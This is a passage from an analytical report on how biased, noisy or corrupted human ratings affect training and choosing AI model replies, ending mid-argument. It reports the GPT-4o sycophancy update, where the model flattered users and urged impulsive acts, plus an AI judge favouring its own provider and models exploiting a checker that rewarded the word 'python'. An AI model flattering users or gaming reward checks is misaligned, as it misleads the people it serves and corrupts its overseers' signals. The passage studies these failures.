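Thresholds also make it hard to tell excellent replies apart. If two replies make average impressions three and four standard deviations above the top cutpoint, both get five stars almost every time, and their average ratings differ by about 0.001 stars. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, consider this a serious problem for recommendation systems, which need to rank the top 1% of items accurately. They model a rating as a comparison between the item and an imaginary one, whose value they estimate from the data. Both ratings and comparisons can then be used to estimate the same scores, so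 an operator can use ratings for broad coverage and save comparisons for the best items.

### Raters with scales of their own

So far every rater has used the same scale, apart from a constant shift. Wang and Shah (2018), in *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9*, drop that assumption. Rater $j$ gives an item of value $x$ the score $f_j(x)$, where $f_j$ is strictly increasing. These functions can differ arbitrarily between raters, but each rater still puts the items in the right order.

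Even so, the averages can rank A and B in the wrong order. Suppose strict raters give A a 3 and B a 2, while lenient raters give A a 5 and B a 4. The old system mostly gave A, with its plain explanation, to teachers, who are strict, and B, with its equations, to hobbyists, who are lenient.

| Reply | Ratings from strict raters | Ratings from lenient raters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 ratings of 3 | 20 ratings of 5 | 3.4 |
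| B | 20 ratings of 2 | 80 ratings of 4 | 3.6 |

Anyone who saw both replies would score A higher, but B has the higher average. The lower confidence bound rule also picks B because both replies have 100 ratings and therefore the same penalty. Collecting ten times as many ratings in the same way wouldn't change the averages.

Random assignment fixes this problem. If each reply goes to equal numbers of strict and lenient raters, A averages 4.0 and B averages 3.0. In general, an action's long-run average rating is then the average of $f_j(r)$ over the whole pool of raters. An average of increasing functions is also increasing, so the pool as a whole has an order-preserving bias even if every rater uses a different scale. The mix of raters only has to be the same for replies to the same prompt, so one prompt can attract stricter raters than another.

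In a deployed product, randomising which reply a user sees may not be enough to make the replies' average ratings comparable, because users decide whether to rate. If strict users seldom rate reply B, its average will still come mainly from lenient users.

An operator who already has a log can't reassign the raters, but may be able to estimate how strict each one is. *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments* (Li, Bampis and colleagues, 2020) describes a standard procedure from the telecommunications industry. It subtracts each item's average from its scores, averages the differences for each rater to estimate that rater's bias, and then subtracts the bias from the rater's original scores.

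We can try this on the two raters from the start of the report. The strict one gave A a 3 and C a 1, and the lenient one gave B a 4 and C a 3. The item averages are 3 for A, 4 for B and 2 for C. The strict rater's scores are 0 and 1 points below these averages, so that rater's estimated bias is −0.5. The lenient rater's is 0.5. Subtracting these biases gives both A and B a score of 3.5. This is better than the raw averages, which rank B first, but it removes only part of the bias.

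Only the strict rater scored A, so that person's strictness lowered A's average and so looked smaller than it was. Li and colleagues therefore repeat the calculation with the corrected scores.

| Round | Estimated bias, strict and lenient | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 and 0 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 | −0.5 and 0.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 |
| 2 | −0.75 and 0.75 | 3.75 | 3.25 | 2 |
| 3 | −0.875 and 0.875 | 3.875 | 3.125 | 2 |
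| Limit | −1 and 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Their method also gives less weight to inconsistent raters, but this makes no difference here because the two raters are equally consistent. A rater who scores at random is estimated to be highly inconsistent and so has little effect on the result.

This works only because both people rated C. Without that shared item, a strict rater's 3 for A and a lenient rater's 4 for B would be consistent with any ranking of A and B. Even when raters share many items, the method recovers quality only up to an additive constant, as comparisons do, because a panel that is one point too generous gives the same ratings as an accurate panel rating items that are one point better.

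Dividing by each rater's spread, as Kreutzer and colleagues did in their translation study, also corrects for people who use more or less of the scale. With few ratings per person, though, the estimates may be too noisy to help. Wang and Shah quote John Langford, who co-chaired the programme of a large machine learning conference in 2012, as saying that the organisers tried normalising reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful".

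It's also possible to combine personal strictness with thresholds. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, do this for AI judges that score other models' replies. The probability of score $k$ is proportional to

$$\exp\Bigl(\sum_{m=1}^{k}(\theta-\delta-\alpha-\tau_m)\Bigr),$$

where $\theta$ is the ability of the model that wrote the reply, $\delta$ the difficulty of the prompt, $\alpha$ the judge's severity and $\tau_m$ a threshold. Severity still acts as a shift, so the formula doesn't cover every increasing function that Wang and Shah allow.

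### When scores are better than rankings

Wang and Shah prove that keeping only the order in which each person put the items, and discarding the ratings, loses useful information even if personal scales can differ in any way at all. According to Fageot and colleagues, most published work favours comparisons, and Wang and Shah's paper is the only one they know of that argues for ratings.

When a coin flip assigns two items to two raters, one each, there are no rankings to use, so an ordinal method can only guess which item is better. Choosing the item with the higher score may do no better than guessing. If the lenient rater always gives the higher score, that rule picks whichever item the lenient rater got and is right half the time. Wang and Shah show that no deterministic rule always beats guessing.

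A randomised rule does. It picks the item with the higher score with probability

$$\frac{1+w(|y_1-y_2|)}{2},$$

where $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the scores and $w$ is any strictly increasing function with values from 0 up to but not including 1, such as $w(x)=x/(1+x)$. The rule trusts a large gap more than a small one.

If the lenient rater gets A and the strict rater gets B, the scores are 5 for A and 2 for B, and the rule picks A with probability $(1+3/4)/2=0.875$. If the lenient rater gets B instead, the scores are 3 for A and 4 for B, and the rule picks A with probability 0.25. Averaging over the coin flip gives 0.5625, which is better than guessing.

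The same thing happens with any increasing scales. If A is better, then A's lead over B under one assignment plus its lead under the other is

$$\bigl[f_1(A)-f_1(B)\bigr]+\bigl[f_2(A)-f_2(B)\bigr]>0,$$

where we write A and B for the values of the two items. When differences in leniency make the worse item win, it therefore wins by less than the better item does under the opposite assignment.

With more raters, the rule can compare random pairs of scores and take a majority vote, and it still beats guessing on every panel. Choosing the higher mean or median doesn't have this guarantee. For any number of raters, Wang and Shah construct a panel in which one person's scores are so high that the item they rate always has the higher mean. This doesn't contradict the argument for random assignment, which was about the long run. On a five-star scale with a stable population of raters, one person's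 influence fades as ratings accumulate, at a rate that depends on the raters' scales.

The result also extends to longer lists, where each person scores a random pair of items. In this case the rankings do carry information, but a rule that also uses the scores is still more likely to recover the whole order than one that uses only the rankings, provided that every true order is equally likely beforehand.

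The rule's advantage over guessing can be very small, and when raters are well calibrated, the rule does worse than always choosing the higher score. In a simulation with item values between 0 and 1, the rule made about 25% fewer errors than guessing when both raters reported the true values, and 9% fewer when one of them added a full point to every score. Always choosing the higher score would have made no errors in the first case and been no better than guessing in the second.

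The theorem is best read as a proof that scores carry extra information. It also requires random assignment. If the log contains only the strict rater's 3 for A and the lenient rater's 4 for B, the rule picks B three times out of four. The paper's main examples are peer review and laboratory tests, in which people take their time. Wang and Shah acknowledge that in quick paid tasks a person's scores may not match their own ranking.

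### What the right order is worth

If the average ratings preserve the order of replies within each prompt, a policy that can choose separately for every prompt needs only those averages, because the reply with the highest average rating is the best one. This holds even if the bias takes a different form for each prompt. The guarantee assumes unlimited data, and Ji and colleagues prove that an order-preserving bias can still make the best reply much slower to find.

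Many operators have less freedom than that. Suppose a company must choose either brief or detailed answers for all users. Half of the prompts are simple questions and half are hard. The average rating is the square of the true reward.

| | Brief: true reward | Brief: average rating | Detailed: true reward | Detailed: average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple questions | 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
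| Hard questions | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.49 |

Within each row, the ratings favour the right style. Over all prompts, the brief style has the higher average rating, 0.50 against 0.49, although its true value is lower by 0.2. The company would choose the wrong style however many ratings it collected, because it has to weigh a gain on simple questions against a loss on hard ones, and squaring has changed the sizes of both. A language model isn't limited to two styles, but a version of this problem arises whenever the same weights serve many prompts.

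Penalising the policy for leaving a reference policy has a similar effect. For one prompt, training then maximises

$$\sum_a\pi(a)\,r(a)-\beta\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_{\rm ref}(a)},$$

where $\pi_{\rm ref}$ is the reference policy and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The solution gives each action a probability proportional to $\pi_{\rm ref}(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}$, so it depends on how much better one action is than another. The table below uses $\beta=0.1$ and a reference policy that gives the better of two replies 10% of the time. The last two columns show how often the trained policy gives the better reply.

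| True rewards | Average ratings | Trained on true rewards | Trained on ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.09 and 0.01 | 45% | 20% |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.81 and 0.49 | 45% | 73% |

The better reply's true reward is 0.2 higher for both prompts, so training on true rewards treats the prompts alike. Training on ratings moves the policy too little for the first prompt and too far for the second, and changing $\beta$ can fix only one of these errors.

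If the ratings rank the replies to each prompt correctly, the policy puts relatively more probability on better replies than the reference policy did, so its true value can't be lower than the reference policy's on any prompt. But it isn't the best compromise between reward and staying close to the reference.

### When people prefer the worse reply

An order-reversing bias gives a worse action the higher average rating in the long run, so collecting more ratings makes the learner more likely to choose that action. In the earlier case, the charming reply C averaged 4.4 in the long run and A only 4.1. If the ratings of both replies have a standard deviation of 1, C has the higher average about 75% of the time with 10 ratings of each reply, 98% of the time with 100, and almost always with 1,000.

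Pessimism, random assignment and corrections for strictness don't help if strict and lenient raters all like C too much. The operator needs information from outside the ratings, such as an expert's check of the facts or a measure of what happened to the user later.

Katoch and colleagues likewise point out that collecting more judgements from AI judges only narrows the confidence interval around a biased estimate. They estimated several biases in an older benchmark that used GPT-4 as the judge. GPT-4 favoured models from its own provider by 0.41 on the log-odds scale, which turns an even contest into about 60 to 40. It also favoured longer answers. These figures come from comparisons as well as scores, so asking which reply is better does not protect against a bias that all judges share.

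### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

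OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and more recent data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It added that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable replies and had probably amplified the shift. In a shorter account published a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

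Before release, OpenAI tried the new model on a small group of users, measuring thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and those users seemed to like it. OpenAI's automated evaluations also generally looked good, but none of those it used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, OpenAI released the model because users had responded well.

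This is what we would expect an operator to see if the ratings had an order-reversing bias. If people give a thumbs up to replies that flatter them, a model that learned to flatter will do well in a trial that counts thumbs. The trial can confirm that training raised the ratings, but not whether higher ratings were a good thing. OpenAI doesn't break the results down by measure, so we don't know whether side-by-side preferences would have revealed the problem.

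The case is weaker evidence about what caused the flattery. OpenAI published no comparison between models trained with and without the thumbs signal, and gave no figure for the signal's weight. According to the first account, the company already used thumbs ratings to shape its models, so the new signal added to an existing practice. The same ratings might have been harmless if they had carried less weight, or if the other changes hadn't weakened the main signal.

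It is also unclear whether OpenAI used the ratings directly. OpenAI says that during training the model writes new replies, which are scored using reward signals. No user has rated those replies, so the company presumably predicted whether users would give them a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. If so, the flattery could reflect what users rewarded, errors in the predictions, or both.

*CharacterFlywheel* links flattery to thumbs more closely, since the reward models that encouraged it were fitted to users' thumbs up. But here too, the policy learned from a fitted model's scores rather than directly from users' thumbs. To separate the effect of the thumbs from that of the fitted model, a developer would have to train three copies of the same model, one with recorded thumbs, one with predicted thumbs and one with neither, and judge them by something other than users' immediate approval.

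## Rating noise and the failure of a cautious learner

Most rating noise does no lasting harm, because independent errors average out. Large errors are also very rare when the noise is normally distributed. The chance that an average is too high by more than $t$ of its own standard deviations is at most $e^{-t^2/2}$, which is about one in 3,000 for $t=4$.

The errors aren't independent if, for example, a slow server annoys everyone who uses the service on a particular day. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and any two have correlation $\kappa$, the variance of the average of $m$ ratings is $\kappa+(1-\kappa)/m$. With $\kappa=0.1$, the standard deviation of the average never falls below about 0.32.

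Light tails matter because a learner may have to compare thousands of actions with one rating each, and its choice then depends on the most extreme rating in the log. If it had many ratings of a single action, their average would eventually settle down even if extreme ratings were fairly common.

### How one rating can beat the penalty

Ji and colleagues prove that the lower confidence bound (LCB) rule can fail for this reason, even if better actions get higher average ratings and the operator knows the variance of the noise. In their theorem, the concentrability coefficient is 2, which would be enough for the loss to shrink like $1/\sqrt n$ if the noise were light-tailed. Instead, the expected suboptimality remains a fixed share of the maximum reward, however large $n$ is.

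The proof uses one prompt with $n^2$ possible replies, where $n$ is the number of ratings. On average, the best reply receives half of the ratings. The other half go to replies drawn at random from the rest, which are all worse than the best by the same fixed amount. Hardly any of these replies appear twice. Among $n/2$ ratings there are about $n^2/8$ pairs, and each pair has a chance of about $1/n^2$ of landing on the same reply, so the expected number of matches is about 1/8. The log therefore contains about $n/2$ replies with a single rating each.

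The noise is a polynomial of degree $q$ in a normal variable $Z$. Leaving out constants, the chance that it exceeds $t$ standard deviations falls like $\exp(-t^{2/q})$. This chance equals $2/n$ when $t$ is about $(\log n)^{q/2}$, so the largest of $n/2$ single ratings lies about that many standard deviations above its mean. The penalty for an action with one rating is $c\sqrt{\log(n^2/\delta)}$ standard deviations, which grows like $(\log n)^{1/2}$. For normal noise, $q=1$, and the largest rating and the penalty grow at the same rate. For larger $q$, the largest rating eventually exceeds the penalty, whatever the constant $c$.

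The table below gives both quantities in standard deviations, with $c=1$ and $\delta=0.1$. The last three columns show the level that we expect one of the $n/2$ single ratings to exceed. The noise $Z\lvert Z\rvert$ comes from Ji and colleagues' example and stands in for $q=2$, because a true polynomial of even degree can't be symmetric.

| Ratings $n$ | Penalty for one rating | Largest $Z$ | Largest $Z\lvert Z\rvert$ | Largest $Z^3$ |
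|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.4 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| 10,000 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 7.2 | 11.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 12.3 | 25.3 |

In the row for 10,000 ratings, the best reply has about 5,000 ratings, so its penalty is only 0.06. If its long-run average is one standard deviation above the others', a worse reply beats it when the worse reply's single rating is about 5.5 standard deviations too high. With $Z\lvert Z\rvert$ noise, on average five of the 5,000 single ratings are that high, and the LCB rule picks a worse reply more than 99% of the time. With normal noise, it does so about once in 10,000 logs.

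Doubling the penalty only delays the failure. The rule then picks a worse reply about 8% of the time with 10,000 ratings, but about 75% of the time with a million.

### What the failure depends on

Like the earlier proof about plain averages, the proof that the LCB rule fails uses a different problem for each number of ratings $n$. The problem has 100 million replies when $n$ is 10,000 and a trillion when $n$ is a million. This rules out a guarantee that covers all problems at once. In any fixed problem, the rule still eventually finds the best reply, although the theorem's wording suggests a single problem on which it keeps failing as data accumulate.

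The failure can also require an enormous number of ratings. In Ji and colleagues' $r^2$ example, the noise is $r^2\varepsilon\lvert\varepsilon\rvert$, with true rewards of 0.75 for the best reply and 0.5 for the others. The noise on the worse replies is a quarter as large as at the top of the scale, so an operator who sets the penalty by the largest variance anywhere on the scale makes it four times as wide as necessary for those replies. If $\varepsilon$ has a standard deviation of 1, $c=1$ and $\delta=0.1$, the chance of failure reaches one half only at about 100 trillion ratings.

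The noise in the theorem has no upper limit, whereas a rating on a 1-to-5 scale can never be more than 4 points above its mean. The Hoeffding penalty is therefore still valid. As Jiang and Xie note, its width depends on the range, and for five stars it is

$$b=4\sqrt{\frac{\log(2SA/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

With 100 million replies, a cautious learner subtracts 13.1 from the rating of a reply that has been rated only once. If that rating is a 5, the lower bound is −8.1, far below the bottom of the scale.

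The operator still has to use the range of the ratings to set the penalty. Suppose 999 users in 1,000 give a bad reply 1 star and the other gives it 5 by accident, while the best reply always gets 4. A bad reply's ratings have a standard deviation of only 0.13, so a penalty scaled to the variance is 0.58 for a single rating. A bad reply whose only rating is an accidental 5 then has a lower bound of 4.42 and ranks above the best reply. If the log contains 5,000 bad replies, each rated once, the chance that at least one has an accidental 5 is over 99%. The penalty is too small even though the operator knows the variance exactly and the ratings are bounded.

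Weighting can also turn bounded ratings into heavy-tailed ones. To estimate how well a new policy would do, operators often multiply each rating by the new policy's probability for the reply and divide by the old policy's. If the old policy gave a reply once in 1,000 times and the new policy would always give it, a rating of 5 counts as 5,000. *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) replaces the plain average of the weighted ratings with one less sensitive to extreme values. If the weighted ratings have a finite moment of order $1+\alpha$, for some $\alpha$ up to 1, the loss shrinks like $n^{-\alpha/(1+\alpha)}$, which is the usual $1/\sqrt n$ when $\alpha=1$.

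Finally, the theorem covers only the LCB rule with this penalty, which fails even though the log contains enough information to find the best reply. On the same data, a learner that ignores every reply with fewer than three ratings will almost certainly find it, because the best reply has thousands of ratings and the others rarely have even two.

### A wider penalty or a better average

Ji and colleagues repair the rule by raising the logarithm to the power $q$:

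$$b=c\sqrt{\frac{V\log^q(SA/\delta)}{m}}.$$

For $q=2$ and 10,000 ratings, the penalty for a reply with a single rating rises from 4.6 to 20.7 standard deviations, well above the largest rating, 7.2. The best reply's penalty is still only 0.29, so the rule chooses it again. But reaching a given penalty now takes $\log^{q-1}(SA/\delta)$ times as many ratings, or 21 times as many for $q=2$ and about 430 times as many for $q=3$.

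Much of this cost is avoidable, because an average of many ratings is close to normal even when single ratings are not. For their $r^2$ example, Ji and colleagues use a penalty with two terms:

$$b=\sqrt{\frac{64\sigma^4 L}{m}}+\frac{8\sigma^2L}{m},\qquad L=\log\frac{SA}{\delta}.$$

The second term allows for the heavier tail. With the numbers above, it makes up 82% of the penalty for an action with one rating, but only 6% for an action with 5,000.

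Either way, the operator has to know how heavy the tails are. Ji and colleagues equate this with knowing the whole noise distribution, which they consider unrealistic for human feedback. An upper limit on $q$ would be enough, apart from the constants, but ratings provide little evidence about events too rare to appear in the log.

Their guarantee for the wider penalty, as stated, also doesn't cover the problem they used to prove the failure. It requires more than $8\log(2SA/\delta)/\bar d$ ratings, where $\bar d$ is the smallest probability of any action that can appear in the log. For the problem with 100 million replies, that is about 34 billion ratings, but the log has 10,000. The wider penalty still works there, as the arithmetic shows. The guarantee also allows for bias, which can slow learning even after the operator has dealt with the noise.

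A learner can do without knowing the shape of the noise if it replaces the plain average. Lugosi and Mendelson (2019) explain in *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* that if we know only the noise's standard deviation $\sigma$, the best general guarantee for an average of $m$ ratings is close to Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds the error by $\sigma/\sqrt{m\delta'}$ with probability $1-\delta'$. To cover 100 million replies with a total failure chance of 0.1, we need $\delta'=10^{-9}$. Even with 5,000 ratings, the bound is then 447 standard deviations, which is too wide to be useful.

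The median-of-means estimator does much better. It works as follows:

1. Split the action's ratings into $k$ groups of equal size.
2. Average each group.
3. Take the median of the $k$ averages.

By Chebyshev's inequality, each group's average is within two of its own standard deviations of the true mean with probability at least 3/4. The median can be further off only if at least half of the groups are, and the chance of that is at most $e^{-k/8}$. With $k=8\log(1/\delta')$ groups, the error is therefore at most

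$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{32\log(1/\delta')}{m}}$$

with probability $1-\delta'$. In our example, this means 166 groups of about 30 ratings each and a margin of 0.36 standard deviations. The groups must contain at least two ratings each, so a reply with fewer than 332 ratings can't win. That rules out the lucky single ratings, but it would also rule out an excellent reply with 300 ratings. The operator still needs an upper limit on $\sigma$ to set the margin.

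According to *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis* (2026), a newer estimator replaces the 32 with a number close to 2 for large samples, without using the variance to compute the estimate. That would cut the margin to about 0.09. So Ji and colleagues' claim that the learner needs to know the shape of the noise is true of the LCB rule with plain averages and a variance-based penalty, but not of cautious learning in general.

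Bubeck, Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2012), in *Bandits with heavy tail*, had already used median-of-means and similar estimators for learners that choose which action to try next. They found that finite variance was enough to match the standard guarantees for light-tailed rewards. Zhu, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, applied median-of-means to fixed datasets. They split the dataset into parts, estimate the value of actions separately on each part and take the median. The spread of the estimates also shows how uncertain they are, so a low quantile can serve as a lower confidence bound. On standard datasets with heavy-tailed rewards, the robust versions of existing algorithms scored about 1.3 to 3 times as high as the originals. Those rewards came from simulated control tasks, so the results show that the method works with extreme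 values but don't show that human ratings contain them.

### Thumbs that point the wrong way

Thumbs ratings can't have heavy tails, but people can press the wrong button. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, study rewards that flip at fixed rates. Let $e_+$ be the chance that an intended thumbs up becomes a thumbs down, and $e_-$ the chance of the opposite error. If a share $p$ of users like a reply, the expected share of recorded thumbs up is

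$$e_-+(1-e_+-e_-)\,p.$$

The average observed rating increases with $p$ as long as $e_++e_-<1$. When the error rates are the same for every reply, flips therefore don't change which reply has the highest average, and an operator who only wants the best reply to each prompt can leave them uncorrected. But flips bring the averages closer together, so the learner needs more ratings to tell the replies apart.

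Correction becomes important when the error rates differ between replies. Suppose the old system gave reply A mainly to phone users, who often hit the wrong button, and reply B mainly to desktop users. Wang and colleagues' correction replaces each recorded rating with a number that has the right average. If a thumbs up is worth 1 and a thumbs down 0, the corrected values are

$$\hat r(\text{up})=\frac{1-e_-}{1-e_+-e_-},\qquad \hat r(\text{down})=\frac{-e_-}{1-e_+-e_-}.$$

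| | Reply A (phones) | Reply B (desktops) |
|---|---|---|
| Users who like the reply | 80% | 70% |
| Error rate in each direction | 30% | 5% |
| Recorded thumbs up | 62% | 68% |
| Corrected value of a thumbs up | 1.75 | 1.06 |
| Corrected value of a thumbs down | −0.75 | −0.06 |
| Average after correction | 0.80 | 0.70 |

The raw ratings favour B, and the corrected ones favour A. We can check the phone column directly, since $0.62\times1.75-0.38\times0.75=0.80$.

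The correction makes the ratings noisier. On phones, the two corrected values are 2.5 apart instead of 1, so the LCB penalty must be 2.5 times as wide, and the learner needs 6.25 times as many ratings to shrink it to its original width. In general, the learner needs $1/(1-e_+-e_-)^2$ times as many ratings. This factor grows without limit as the error rates approach a total of 1, where a thumbs up is equally likely whether or not the user liked the reply.

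For a scale with more levels, Wang and colleagues put the error rates in a matrix $C$, whose entry $c_{jk}$ is the probability that a person who means level $j$ records level $k$. If $C$ is invertible, the corrected values are $C^{-1}R$, where $R$ is the vector of levels. A five-star scale has 20 independent error rates, and estimating them all takes a lot of data.

Wang and colleagues also estimate the rates from repeated observations. They treat the most common reward for each action as the true one and count every other reward as an error. This requires each action to have a single true reward, so it is a poor fit for human opinion. If 70% of users give a reply a thumbs up, majority voting counts the other 30% of ratings as errors, whether those users pressed the wrong button or simply disliked the reply. An operator could instead ask a sample of users to confirm what they meant.

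Wang and colleagues added artificial errors to the rewards of games. Averaged over five Atari games, correction with estimated error rates raised scores by 84.6% at a noise level of 0.1 and by 80.8% at 0.3. But in *Seaquest*, correction lowered the score at the higher noise level from about 409 to 262. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) later extended the error matrix to continuous rewards by dividing their range into intervals. Its method also allows errors that change which policy is best.

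Since then, researchers have studied the same problem in language models that train on automatically checked answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies and concludes that random errors mostly slow learning. In one of them, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, and a 7-billion-parameter model still scored 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without flips. A different model's training collapsed at 30%, so tolerance varies a lot. When the errors came from real checkers, corrections that used known or estimated error rates gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward.

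These corrections assume that errors depend only on whether the answer is right. When researchers took the wrong reference answers from the model's own mistakes, one such correction failed even with the true error rates. Errors that a model can learn to trigger are far worse. In one experiment, accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6% when a checker wrongly rewarded the word "python". The models in these studies produced new answers throughout training, so they could discover such errors. A policy trained directly on a fixed log can only learn errors already in it, but if users reward a particular phrase regardless of quality, a correction for random flips won't remove that bias either.

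### Ratings altered on purpose

Some false ratings are deliberate, such as a seller's fake reviews or a campaign against a particular kind of answer. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, assume that an attacker sees the whole log and can rewrite any fraction $\epsilon$ of its records. They prove that any learner's loss can then be of order $SA\epsilon$ in a contextual bandit with $S$ contexts, $A$ actions and rewards between 0 and 1, even if the attacker changes only the ratings.

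For example, suppose one prompt has ten replies, each with 100 thumbs ratings, and an attacker can change 1% of the log, or ten ratings. Spread evenly, these changes would have little effect, but concentrated on one reply they can move its average by 0.1. Suppose the log shows 65% thumbs up for reply X, 60% for reply Y and less for the rest. X's true figure may be 65%, which makes it the best reply, or it may be 55%, with ten ratings changed from down to up. The log is the same in both cases, so whether the learner picks X or Y, its choice is 0.05 worse than the best reply in one of them. A log 100 times larger doesn't help if the attacker still controls 1% of it. With 100 replies and ten ratings each, the attacker could replace every rating of one reply.

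A cautious learner can allow for the attack by increasing its penalty. On a scale from 0 to 1, $\epsilon n$ altered ratings can move the average of an action with $m$ ratings by at most $\epsilon n/m$, so adding this amount to the penalty keeps the lower bounds valid. With 1,000 ratings and $\epsilon=0.01$, the extra penalty is 0.02 for an action with 500 ratings and 1 for an action with ten. Zhang and colleagues' penalty, designed for linear models with incomplete coverage, leads to a loss that grows with $\sqrt\epsilon$. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, 2023) gives less weight to uncertain records. In linear problems, the loss from corruption is then proportional to the total corruption divided by $n$, which matches the known lower bound on this loss.

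Comparisons can be corrupted too. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2024) applies the same attack model to them, where the attacker can change the stated preference or the outputs being compared.

The extra penalty requires an upper limit on $\epsilon$. Zhang and colleagues prove that without full coverage, no learner can handle corrupted ratings without such a limit and still be reliable on clean data. Suppose reply A has 100 ratings, all thumbs up, and reply B has 9,900, half of them thumbs up. If the log is clean, A is better, and any learner that eventually finds the best reply in clean logs must choose it. But if an attacker controls 1% of the log, all 100 ratings of A could be fake, and A might be a reply that nobody likes. A's true share of thumbs up would then be 0.5 lower than B's.

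With 5,000 ratings for each reply, the same attacker could move either average by only 0.02, and the learner wouldn't need to know $\epsilon$. An operator who can't collect more ratings has to use information other than the scores, such as whether the 100 ratings of A came from accounts created on the same day.

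## Bias that keeps the order but hides small differences

If people give almost the same scores to replies whose true rewards differ, an operator may need an enormous log, even when nobody tampers with it, the noise is mild, and better replies always get higher average ratings. Ji and colleagues argue that such a bias can slow learning from a rate of $1/\sqrt n$ to $1/n^{1/4}$, and they count this as another disadvantage of using ratings directly. A bias can slow learning this much, but the one in their example doesn't.

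### Flat and steep parts of the rating curve

Suppose a reply with true reward $r$ has an average rating of $r^2$, and single ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5 around that average, whatever the reply. Replies with true rewards of 0 and 0.1 then have long-run averages of 0 and 0.01. With $m$ ratings of each reply, the difference between the two observed averages has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5^2}{m}+\frac{0.5^2}{m}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.5}{m}}.$$

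For the better reply to come out ahead in 95% of logs, the long-run difference of 0.01 has to be 1.645 standard errors. Solving for $m$ gives

$$m=0.5\left(\frac{1.645}{0.01}\right)^2\approx 13{,}500.$$

If average ratings equalled true rewards, the difference would be 0.1, and about 135 ratings of each reply would be enough. The bias makes the difference ten times smaller, so the learner needs a hundred times as many ratings.

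The cost depends on where the two replies lie on the curve.

| True rewards | Gap between average ratings | Ratings needed per reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.1 | 0.01 | 13,500 |
| 0.2 and 0.3 | 0.05 | 540 |
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.11 | 110 |
| 0.9 and 1.0 | 0.19 | 37 |
| Any pair 0.1 apart, no bias | 0.10 | 135 |

The curve is almost flat near zero, so people give a worthless reply and a slightly useful one nearly the same rating. It is steeper than a straight line near the top, where the bias helps by exaggerating the differences between good replies.

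### Where the slow rate comes from

Now let the rewards be 0 and $\Delta$, and split $n$ ratings equally between the two replies. The standard error of the difference is then exactly $1/\sqrt n$. The average ratings differ by $\Delta^2$, which equals one standard error when

$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n^{1/4}}.$$

At that gap, the learner picks the worse reply about 16% of the time and loses $\Delta$ when it does. Without the bias, one standard error is a gap of $1/\sqrt n$.

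| Total ratings $n$ | Gap of one standard error, no bias | Same, with average rating $r^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.032 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.0001 | 0.010 |

Each row uses a different pair of replies. For any fixed pair, the chance of a mistake eventually falls exponentially as ratings accumulate, so the slow rate applies to the hardest pair at each sample size.

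With this curve, the hard cases are also confined to prompts where even the best reply is nearly worthless. The proof for the lower confidence bound (LCB) rule limits the gap in average ratings to $2b$, twice the best reply's penalty. If the best reply is worth $r^*$ and the chosen one $\hat r$, then

$$r^*-\hat r=\frac{(r^*)^2-\hat r^2}{r^*+\hat r}\le\frac{2b}{r^*}.$$

When the best reply is worth 0.5, the loss is at most $4b$, which shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$.

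### The general theorem

Ji and colleagues state a version for any bias that meets the three conditions of their rating model. Their problem has one prompt and two replies, each equally likely to appear in the log. Coverage is therefore as good as it can be, and pessimism has nothing to correct. They conclude that the expected suboptimality can still be as large as

$$c_0\,\bar h^{-1}\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{V}{n}}\right),$$

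whatever penalty the learner uses. As before, $\bar h$ turns true rewards into average ratings and $V$ bounds the variance of a rating. The constant $c_0$ depends on the noise. For $\bar h(r)=r^2$ the inverse is the square root, and the expression becomes $c_0V^{1/4}/n^{1/4}$.

The argument has four steps:

1. Choose two rewards that differ by $\Delta=\bar h^{-1}(\sqrt{V/n})$.
2. Use the third condition of the rating model, $\bar h(r_1)-\bar h(r_2)\le C\,\bar h(r_1-r_2)$, to show that the average ratings differ by at most $C\sqrt{V/n}$.
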